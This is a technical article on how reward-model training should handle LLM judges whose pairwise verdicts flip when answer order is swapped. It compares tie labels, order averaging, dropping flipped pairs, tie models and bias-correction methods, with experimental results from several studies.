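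If the preference is undetermined, the developer can record no label or a range. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that standard training assumes each annotator has a preference that the task captures, and that this assumption holds much better for some tasks and annotators than for others. Goldin and Reck's method, applied earlier to two groups of 100 raters, could only place the share who preferred x between 40 and 70 percent. The developer could train on a range like this by setting the slope of the loss to zero while the predicted probability is inside it, and using the nearer end as the label otherwise. The reward gap could then settle anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.85. Unlike a missing label, this would rule out a large gap in either direction.

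### Common rules on an uncertain and a biased rater

Developers often apply one rule to every flip because they don't know which reading is correct. The table compares four rules on two of the raters from the first section, the uncertain one (d = 0.2, b = 0) and the biased one (d = 1, b = 3). Its figures apply when each rater judges many pairs with the same gap and pull, and the reward model fits the average label exactly. The last column gives the share of pairs each rule keeps, first for the uncertain rater and then for the biased one.

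| Rule | Uncertain: average label | Gap learned | Biased: average label | Gap learned | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once, with x first | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 100%, 100% |
| Ask in both orders, count a flip as one half | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 100%, 100% |
| Average the log-odds of the two orders | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 100%, 100% |
| Ask in both orders, drop flips | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 50%, 13% |

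Counting a flip as one half is the same as order averaging. A swap gives a label of 1 if the rater picks x twice, 0 if the rater picks y twice, and ½ for a flip, so the expected label is

P1P2 + ½[P1(1 − P2) + (1 − P1)P2] = (P1 + P2) / 2.

The first section found this average to be about 0.55 for both raters, so the reward model learns nearly the same gap from both. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a related rule to pick the best of several candidate solutions. If the two orders disagree, it picks the winner at random. Using this rule to label training data would give the same average label but add noise. For the biased rater, the variance of the label would be about eight times as large as when each disagreement gets a label of one half.

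Order averaging also shrinks some gaps more than others. With a pull of 3, a gap of 1 becomes 0.2, a gap of 3 becomes 1.1, and a gap of 6 becomes 3.7. Suppose x is better than y by 3 and y is better than z by 3, so x is better than z by 6. The averaged labels imply gaps of 1.1, 1.1 and 3.7, and no set of three scores fits all of them. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any scores if there is a pull and the comparisons include a triangle like this one. They add that the misfit can be small in practice if the pull is weak, or if all the gaps are small, since averaging then shrinks them by almost the same factor.

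Averaging the log-odds across the two orders avoids the problem because it recovers d, but one answer in each order isn't enough to estimate those log-odds. If the judge's probabilities aren't available, the practical approach is to pool many pairs and fit the positional pull as part of the loss.

### Dropping flips doubles the gap

Many developers keep a pair only if the judge names the same winner in both orders. This removes the pull completely, because the odds of x over y among the pairs that remain are

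P1P2 / [(1 − P1)(1 − P2)] = e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d).

The log-odds are 2d, so the reward model learns twice the true gap. This happens because a pair is kept only if two independent answers agree, and agreement is stronger evidence than a single answer. A rater who chooses x 55 percent of the time will choose it in about 60 percent of the cases where the two answers agree.

The doubling is less harmful than the uneven shrinkage from order averaging, because it affects every pair equally and so leaves the ranking intact. When developers use a reward model to train a language model, they usually penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives the standard result that training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant factor, where r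 is the answer's score. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β, and doubling β undoes it. Alternatively, developers can replace Δ with 2Δ in the loss, so that the reward model learns d itself. That would also help with a mixed dataset, where some pairs passed a two-order check and others had only one answer. Without the adjustment, the gaps learned from the checked pairs would be on twice the scale of the rest.

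The loss of data is harder to repair. The share of pairs that survive is cosh(d) / (cosh(d) + cosh(b)). With a pull of b = 3, this is 9 percent for equally good options (d = 0), 13 percent at a gap of d = 1, 50 percent at d = 3 and 88 percent at d = 5. The surviving pairs are mostly easy comparisons, so a reward model trained on them has few examples for learning to tell similar answers apart.

The agreement rule would discard even more pairs from some real judges. In the experiment with news summaries, Zhang and colleagues counted a mismatch of some kind on 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,000 pairs. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found that qwen3.5, one of the judges of edited images it examined, reversed its verdict on 60.9 percent of swapped pairs but on only 10.5 percent of identical repeats. The study says the agreement rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability. It also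 describes a more lenient version, which keeps the winner if one order gives a winner and the other gives a tie. This saves some pairs but still discards those with opposite verdicts.

This algebra assumes logistic noise, independent answers and a pull that adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever option it favors. For a rater with no pull, the doubling requires only independence, because the odds of two agreeing answers are the square of the odds of one. The cancellation of b requires all three assumptions, although b may differ from pair to pair.

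Independence is doubtful for judges that run at temperature 0. Such a judge has no choice noise, but it may have quirks about particular texts that the reward model can't predict. These act as noise in training, and the same quirk affects both orders. If the two answers share this noise completely, the odds among the surviving pairs become σ(d − b) / σ(−d − b). The learned gap in the uncertain case is then 0.2, which is not doubled, so halving the scores would be wrong. In the biased case the gap is 1.9, and halving would be nearly right. Order averaging and a pull fitted in the loss don't have this problem, because they depend only on how often the judge chooses x in each order.

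### Ties that raters state and ties that flips imply

Recording a tie as one half is a workaround for a model with no outcome for ties. Statisticians have two standard ways to give ties their own probability, and Chen and colleagues explain the reasoning behind each.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a rater can't perceive a difference below some threshold α and declares a tie instead:

P(x wins) = σ(d − α)

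P(y wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(x wins) − P(y wins).

Davidson (1970) wanted the odds of x winning against y winning to stay at e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Writing S for e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν, his model is

P(x wins) = e^(d/2) / S

P(y wins) = e^(−d/2) / S

P(tie) = 2ν / S.

A larger ν means more ties. Chen and colleagues choose α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good options tie half the time in both models. At a gap of 1, x wins, ties and loses 48, 42 and 11 percent of the time under Rao and Kupper's model, and 39, 47 and 14 percent under Davidson's. (The first three add up to 101 because of rounding.)

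In both models, a tie pulls the scores together, as a label of one half does. But fitting either model to the ties and wins together can still recover the right gap, because it predicts many ties at a gap of 1. Recording the ties as one half makes the estimated gap too small. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the size of this error for raters who follow Rao and Kupper's model but must pick a winner, and choose at random when they see a tie. With α = log 3, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51.

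Their result, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie, is ½[σ(d + α) + σ(d − α)]. This is the order-averaging formula with the threshold α in place of the pull b. If the rater always takes the first slot when undecided, instead of guessing at random, the match also holds for each order separately. The chance of choosing x is then σ(d + α) when x comes first and σ(d − α) when x comes second, which are P1 and P2 for a biased rater with b = α. The ambiguity between indecision and pull described earlier can therefore hold at every gap. If ties were allowed, though, an undecided rater with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 3 would declare a tie 86 percent of the time, while the biased rater would have no reason to declare one.

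Suppose a developer nevertheless records every flip as a tie and fits Davidson's model. The proportions of steady choices of x, steady choices of y and flips, derived in the first section, are e^d : e^−d : e^b + e^−b. These match Davidson's formula exactly, with a gap of 2d and ν = cosh(b). Halving the fitted gap therefore recovers d without discarding any pairs, provided that the pull is the same size throughout. But ν no longer describes how readily the rater sees two options as equal. It is 1 for the uncertain rater and about 10 for the biased one, even though the biased rater would rarely call anything a tie.

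Brocai and Becker interpret flips on very close pairs as the judge's way of marking them "too close to score", which would make a flip equivalent to a stated tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges from the DeepSeek and Claude families compared identical plain texts and returned a tie every time, in both orders. But order affected their choices when only one of the texts displayed what looked like citations. Since these judges could return a tie when the texts were equal, their flips on the other pairs probably didn't mean a tie. The result also weakens the assumption that order exerts a constant pull, because the order effect appeared only with the apparent citations.

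### One rater's confidence and the share of people who agree

A label of 0.7 can mean that each rater would choose x seven times in ten, or that seven raters in ten always choose x and the other three always choose y. The loss produces a gap of 0.85 in both cases. More evidence or more care might settle the question in the first case, but in the second the raters have no doubts and want different things.

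*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels can come from pooling annotators' votes or from asking each annotator for a probability. The two methods measure different things, because pooled votes mix each annotator's own probability with disagreement between annotators. In the model used by *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each annotator has a private probability of choosing x, and every question goes to a randomly drawn annotator, so the data show only the average of those probabilities. If half the annotators have a gap of +3 and the other half −3, the average is one half, and the reward model learns to rate the answers as equally good, although no annotator believes they are.

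Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer that answer. This makes the label a population share, but annotators then have to guess what other people think. An annotator who strongly prefers x but expects everyone else to be evenly split would have to answer "same".

Opposed preferences are common in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Most disagreements came from personal taste or unclear requests, and few from mistakes. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better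 gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people differed over how much detail they wanted. A tie would be the wrong label for such a pair even if the votes split evenly. The paper proposes reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread can represent disagreement.

Asking each rater twice can separate doubt from disagreement. Let p be a rater's chance of choosing x, and suppose the order has no effect and the two answers are independent. The share of raters who choose x both times is the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p across raters. If everyone has p = 0.7, 49 percent choose x twice, the variance is zero, and 42 percent of raters change their answer. If 70 percent always choose x and 30 percent never do, 70 percent choose x twice, the variance is 0.21, and nobody changes their answer.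 When the order does have an effect, the options have to appear in the same order both times, or answers that change because of the order will look like doubt.

This measures the spread of opinion on one pair, not the whole pattern of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators differ, recovering that pattern requires rankings of at least three answers rather than pairwise choices.

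Keeping both kinds of information requires at least two numbers per pair. For image labels, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) stores a distribution over the possible labels and a separate score for how unsure each annotator was. For a preference pair, the share of people who choose x could serve as the label q, and the raters' consistency could set the weight w. This weighting gives more influence to people who answer consistently, who may be no better informed than those who hesitate.

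## What experiments show about ties, dropped pairs and corrected labels

In theory, counting a flip as one half shrinks some gaps more than others, and dropping flips doubles every gap. Researchers have tested these rules in evaluations, which compare a judge's verdicts with human ones, and in training experiments, which fit a reward model to the labels and then test the model. The best rule can differ between the two settings, because an evaluation may give no credit for a tie, while in training a tie is a label that brings the two options' scores closer together.

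### Counting flips as ties in an evaluation

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared several ways of using a judge, with five models from 2024 and 2025. The simplest was to ask once, in one order. Another was to ask in both orders and record a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. A combined method used the same tie rule with a longer prompt that told the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step. Judges could answer "tie" under every method.

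Soumik took 400 test pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. A verdict was correct only if it matched the label, so a tie counted as wrong when one answer was labeled better. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | MT-Bench: one order | Flips as ties | Combined | LLMBar: one order | Flips as ties | Combined |
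|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the tie rule alone helped every judge a little, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it did not survive correction for multiple tests. On LLMBar, the rule cost every judge between 1.5 and 11.1 points. The losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama did survive correction. (Soumik's text puts the range at 3 to 13 points, but the 13-point loss is Llama's with the combined method.)

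Differences in the labels explain much of the contrast between MT-Bench and LLMBar. People called 24 percent of the MT-Bench pairs ties, whereas four of the five judges called only 3 or 4 percent ties when asked once. Counting their flips as ties brought them closer to the human rate. LLMBar's labels include no ties, so every tie a judge gave there was an error.

The MT-Bench results also show roughly how often a flip coincides with a human tie. The rule added 53 ties to Llama's verdicts, of which 26 matched a human tie, 14 replaced a correct winner and the other 13 presumably replaced a wrong one. People had called a tie on about half of the pairs that the rule changed, twice the rate in the whole sample. The same arithmetic gives 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This calculation assumes that the judge gave the same verdicts in the original order both times. That can't be true of Gemini 2.5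 Flash, because more of its verdicts changed between right and wrong than the rule could have altered.

A flip is some evidence that people would see the answers as equal, but people chose a winner on roughly half of the flipped pairs.

### Lost correct verdicts and lost wrong ones

Soumik concludes that the tie rule hurts on LLMBar because it throws away correct verdicts on clear-cut cases. That is true, but it also throws away wrong ones. Suppose a judge always names a winner, picks the better answer in both orders on a share r of pairs, and flips on a share f. A flip is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the judge's accuracy in a single order, averaged over the two orders, is

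r + f/2.

If flips count as ties and a tie earns no credit, accuracy falls by f/2, to r. If a tie earned half a point, accuracy would not fall at all. The size of the loss therefore measures how often the judge flips, and is little evidence of whether the flipped verdicts were worth keeping.

GPT-4o lost 11.1 points, which implies that it flipped on about 22 percent of the LLMBar pairs. A developer who dropped those pairs would have had labels that were about 80 percent correct on the remaining 78 percent, compared with 73 percent correct on all the pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropping flips would have raised accuracy from 83.5 to about 89 percent and removed 15 percent of the pairs. These estimates assume that the judges rarely declared ties on LLMBar and that the order Soumik used for the single verdicts was typical.

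Recording those flips as ties would give a reward model false labels, because one answer in every LLMBar pair is better. Dropping the pairs would avoid the false ties, but it would also remove the deceptive answers that a reward model most needs to learn about. A better judge would avoid both problems. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 74 to 87 percent when it reasoned step by step, with each pair shown in a single order.

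### Why a longer prompt left Claude with fewer ties

On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 33 percent of pairs to be ties under the tie rule, but only 12 percent under the combined method. Soumik attributes the drop to the longer prompt, which he says makes verdicts more consistent between the two orders, leaving fewer disagreements to turn into ties. He also describes smaller drops for the two Gemini models, but his counts show slight rises, from 14 to 16 percent and from 13 to 16 percent. Llama's ties also rose, from 17 to 20 percent, and GPT-4o's stayed at 21 percent.

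Even for Claude, greater consistency may not be the main reason recorded ties fell. Claude was the only judge that often answered "tie", doing so on 98 of the 400 pairs when asked once but on only 14 when Soumik told it to reason first. A recorded tie can come from a disagreement between the two orders or from two verdicts of "tie", so a prompt that discourages Claude from answering "tie" will reduce the total even if disagreements stay as common as before.

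The counts are consistent with that possibility. If Claude gave the same 98 ties when the order was swapped, only 33 of the 131 ties under the simple rule came from disagreements. If the combined prompt discouraged ties as much as reasoning alone did, at least 36 of its 50 ties came from disagreements. Checking whether consistency improved would require the separate verdicts for each order.

Claude had fewer ties here and also judged better, as its agreement with people rose by more than ten points. But a longer prompt doesn't reliably reduce flips, as the other judges' results show, and it can make verdicts worse, as it did for Llama on LLMBar.

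### Using the probabilities behind a verdict

A judge that flips may still lean toward one answer. Suppose it gives x a 90 percent chance when x comes first and a 40 percent chance when x comes second. Its most likely verdicts are x and then y, which the tie rule records as one half. The average of the two probabilities is 0.65, which keeps the lean toward x. (Averaging the log-odds instead, which removes the pull, gives 0.71.)

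In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such leans are informative. They compared the judge's most likely verdict with the mean of all its possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. They tested four judges, with and without written reasoning, in three formats: scoring each answer separately, scoring both in one prompt, and naming the better one. A correct winner earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

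The format in which the judge names a winner is closest to the flips discussed here, because Wang and colleagues asked for the winner in both orders. The table shows accuracy with written reasoning on RewardBench, whose answer pairs are labelled with the better answer, and on MT-Bench pairs where every human rater agreed.

| Judge | RewardBench: single verdicts | Mean | MT-Bench: single verdicts | Mean |
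|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 88.6% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 63.9% | 51.5% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6% | 69.7% | 51.5% | 75.4% |

A judge that flipped on every pair would score 50 percent with single verdicts. Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B scored close to 50 percent on MT-Bench, but about three times in four their probabilities favoured the answer that people preferred. This supports the finding of Yin and colleagues that a judge can still have a preference when its verdict flips. Recording these pairs as ties would have discarded that preference.

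The gain was small for GPT-4o, whose single verdicts were already good. The lean can also be wrong. Without written reasoning, Prometheus-2-7B scored 43.0 percent on MT-Bench with single verdicts and 33.4 percent with the mean, so its probabilities mostly favoured the answer that people rejected.

A related result suggests how strong the label for such a lean should be. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal on 17 percent of RewardBench pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35 percent. On those pairs, the answer with the higher mean score was the better one 72 and 69 percent of the time, respectively. At 72 percent accuracy, labeling that answer a certain winner, with a label of 1, gives an average squared error of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for a tie and 0.20 for a label of 0.72. A soft label is therefore best, but choosing its value requires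 checking the judge against known answers.

Written reasoning makes these probabilities less useful, because a judge that has just written an argument for one answer puts nearly all the probability on it. When GPT-4o named a winner on MT-Bench, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. In the two scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But the smaller judges needed reasoning to name a winner well, so a developer may have to choose between better verdicts and more informative probabilities. Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the results would be one way to get both, though it would take more computation.

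### Correcting for order and then for people

Averaging probabilities still shrinks preferences when there is a pull. DIAL, the method by Cai and colleagues, estimates each judge's pull and removes it. It then deals with a separate problem, which is that a judge with no pull can still disagree with people. The method has four steps:

1. Fit each judge's comparisons with a score for every item and one position pull.
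2. Discard the pulls and combine the judges' scores into a consensus.
3. Use a small set of human comparisons to stretch or shrink the consensus until it predicts them best.
4. Let the human comparisons change the consensus itself, by an amount that depends on how well the result predicts human comparisons left out of the fit.

The third step needs fewer human labels because it has little to estimate. Ranking 20 chatbots from human comparisons alone means estimating 19 differences in score. If the judges' consensus is right apart from its scale, only the scale has to be estimated. Cai and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the expected excess error is proportional to the number of quantities estimated, so here it would be one nineteenth as large.

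Most of the exact figures for gains come from simulations. In one, four judges compared ten items, and one item of each pair came first 75 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the true order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. With 200 human comparisons or fewer, human data alone gave a τ of 0.75, and the version of DIAL that stops after the third step gave 0.98. The imbalance in order made methods that ignored the order of the options do worse.

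The fourth step matters when the judges are unreliable. Cai and colleagues added errors that recurred whenever a judge saw the same pair, as errors caused by a judge's quirks about particular texts would. With 800 human comparisons, stopping after the third step gave a τ of 0.78 to 0.90, depending on the number of judge comparisons, while human data alone gave 0.89. The full method gave 0.91 to 0.93.

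They also tested the assumption that each judge has the same pull on every pair, which the experiments by Yin and colleagues put in doubt. When the pull varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, the full method's τ fell from 0.97 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 from human data alone. But this variation was random in the simulation. Yin and colleagues suggest that the pull helps good options and hurts poor ones, and variation of that kind could lower τ more.

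Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human comparisons, with every pair in both orders. They then took the five most order-sensitive judges and discarded 95 percent of the swapped copies, so nearly all the remaining comparisons used one order. A simple pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed stable. DIAL also stayed stable after they added eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90 percent of the time regardless of the answers. This is good evidence for estimating the effect of order when a developer can't ask every question twice.

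On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, human comparisons alone gave finite scores in every trial only once there were 800 of them. DIAL agreed well with the final human ranking using fewer human comparisons. But when Cai and colleagues used judgments from all 21 judges, letting human comparisons alter the consensus added little because the consensus was already well estimated.

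Correcting for order did not make the consensus right for everyone. For the 828 Chatbot Arena records with non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the overall consensus in every usable trial, but never rejected a consensus fitted to those records alone. A developer who corrects for order and calibrates on mostly English data could still train on the wrong preferences for other users.

Cai and colleagues left out verdicts of "tie" and report that counting them as half a win for each side led to the same broad conclusions. These were ties that judges stated, and they made up 7 to 11 percent of the verdicts. The choice between dropping and halving could matter more for flips, which can be far more common. DIAL ranks chatbots and doesn't train a reward model, so its gains may not carry over to reward models.

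### Training on ties and soft labels

The clearest training results are from 2024 and come from small models. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained reward models with one and two billion parameters on a public set of preference pairs. A much larger reward model supplied the probability that one answer was better, and the researchers used it to make four kinds of label: the probability itself, five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), three levels (loss, tie and win), and two levels.

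They drew the coarser labels at random, keeping the average the same. If the probability is 0.8, the two-level label is a win 80 percent of the time and a loss 20 percent of the time, while the three-level label is a win 60 percent of the time and a tie 40 percent of the time. Both average 0.8, but the variance is 0.16 with two levels and 0.06 with three. A tie option therefore makes the labels less noisy without changing what the reward model should learn.

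The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which has different kinds of questions from the training data. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Label | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from adding ties, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points in both models. The full probability added only another 1.2 to 1.8 points. On questions like those in training, accuracy differed by less than one point across the four labels.

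The experiment is good evidence for counting a flip as one half when flips come from noise. If a rater has no pull toward either position, asking in both orders and counting a flip as one half also keeps the average label correct, and it halves the variance. A pull breaks the condition that Liu, Pan and colleagues rely on, that labels are right on average. With the biased rater from the first section, more precise labels would only make the reward model learn the wrong number more reliably.

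### How many ties are too many

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share labelled as ties. In the table, "Similar" is accuracy on questions like those in training. The loss measures how far the reward model's probabilities are from the larger model's, and lower is better. A model that gives each option in every pair a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69.

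| Share of ties | Llama: similar | RewardBench | Loss | Gemma: similar | RewardBench | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

When the training data contained only ties, the reward models learned to give every answer the same score, which is the easiest way to fit such data. When ties made up 25 to 75 percent of the data, they raised accuracy on similar questions by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that including some ties improves learning. On RewardBench, however, three of the six mixtures did better than training without ties and three did worse, mostly by amounts close to the variation between runs.

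The effect on the loss is much larger. Without ties, Gemma picked the right answer 94 percent of the time on similar questions, but its loss was far higher than if it had given every pair even odds. It must have been extremely confident about some pairs that were close or that it got wrong. This matters when the scores are used to train a language model, because the training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as which is higher. Training with ties led the reward models to give some pairs similar scores.

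The experiment also bears indirectly on dropping pairs. Liu, Pan and colleagues say that discarding tied pairs would do worse than having no ties in the first place, because discarding them shrinks the dataset. Their design doesn't test this, since every run has the same number of pairs. A direct test would compare a set that is half ties with the same set after removing the ties.

### Whether ties need a model of their own

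Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that labeling ties as one half isn't enough, and that training should use Rao and Kupper's tie model. They point to pairs in a well-known dataset where people had to choose a winner. In one pair, a user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. Across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the average difference between the two answers' scores was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the recorded choice is almost no evidence that one answer is better.

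To test the idea, they had open-weight language models label ties in an existing dataset. They report that training with the tie model consistently beat training with plain Bradley-Terry. For datasets without ties, they propose correcting the loss to undo the expected shrinkage. They say their main limitation is the lack of human-labelled ties.

Liu, Pan and colleagues reject the tie model for reward training because it adds a threshold that developers have to tune and would need more thresholds to handle labels such as "slightly better". They also argue that predicting ties is useful in football, where draws matter, but that a reward model only has to show which answers people tend to prefer.

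The two sets of experiments don't settle the dispute because neither compares the tie model with a label of one half on the same ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu compare the tie model with plain Bradley-Terry, and Liu, Pan and colleagues compare labels under a single loss.

The formulas in the previous section suggest that correcting for position matters more than the choice of how to handle ties. With the threshold used there, treating ties as one half shrinks gaps of up to 3 by 15 to 25 percent, which is nearly a uniform change of scale. A position pull of 3 shrinks the same gaps by more than 60 percent, and a tie model alone does not correct this.

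None of these experiments trains a separate reward model under each rule on the same set of verdicts collected in both orders. The evidence for counting a flip as half a win for each option, dropping it or correcting for order bias therefore comes from different data and different measures, and the ties in the training experiments did not come from flips.

### Training judges not to flip

A developer can train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders instead of repairing the labels. Cai and colleagues mention two projects from 2026, FairJudge and *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, that reduce order effects by training the judge. A lower flip rate after such training could mean that the judge has become better at comparing answers, or that it has learned to give consistent verdicts even when it is uncertain.

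In the model with two quantities, training can make flips rarer by reducing the pull b or by inflating the gap d, but only reducing b is an improvement. For example, the uncertain rater from the first section has no pull and chooses x 55 percent of the time. To lower its flip rate to 10 percent, training would have to make it choose one answer 95 percent of the time, without giving it any new reason to prefer that answer.

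The training target can avoid this by penalising only a difference between the judge's probabilities in the two orders. The uncertain rater then incurs no penalty, because it gives x a 55 percent chance both times. The biased rater would move from 98 and 12 percent to the same figure in both orders, ideally 73 percent. If a developer sampled its answers, it would still flip on 39 percent of swaps, but those flips would reflect real uncertainty. Penalising every flip would instead reward false confidence on close pairs.

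A judge that gives the same probabilities in both orders can still judge badly, because it may be following any feature of the texts that stays the same after a swap. Soumik gave five judges pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average and agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs. The judges' preference held after averaging over both orders, so training them to be consistent across orders wouldn't remove it. If that training also pushed them to be decisive on close pairs, they might rely on formatting even more.

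A fair test would use the pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order before training but no longer does. If the training improved its judgment, its new verdicts should match careful human labels well over half the time on pairs with a clear winner. If they match only about half the time, the judge has replaced one arbitrary way of choosing with another that is harder to detect, because asking in both orders will no longer reveal it. On pairs that people consider equal, the judge should declare a tie or give probabilities near one half, so if it often picks the same winner in both orders, that would count against the training.
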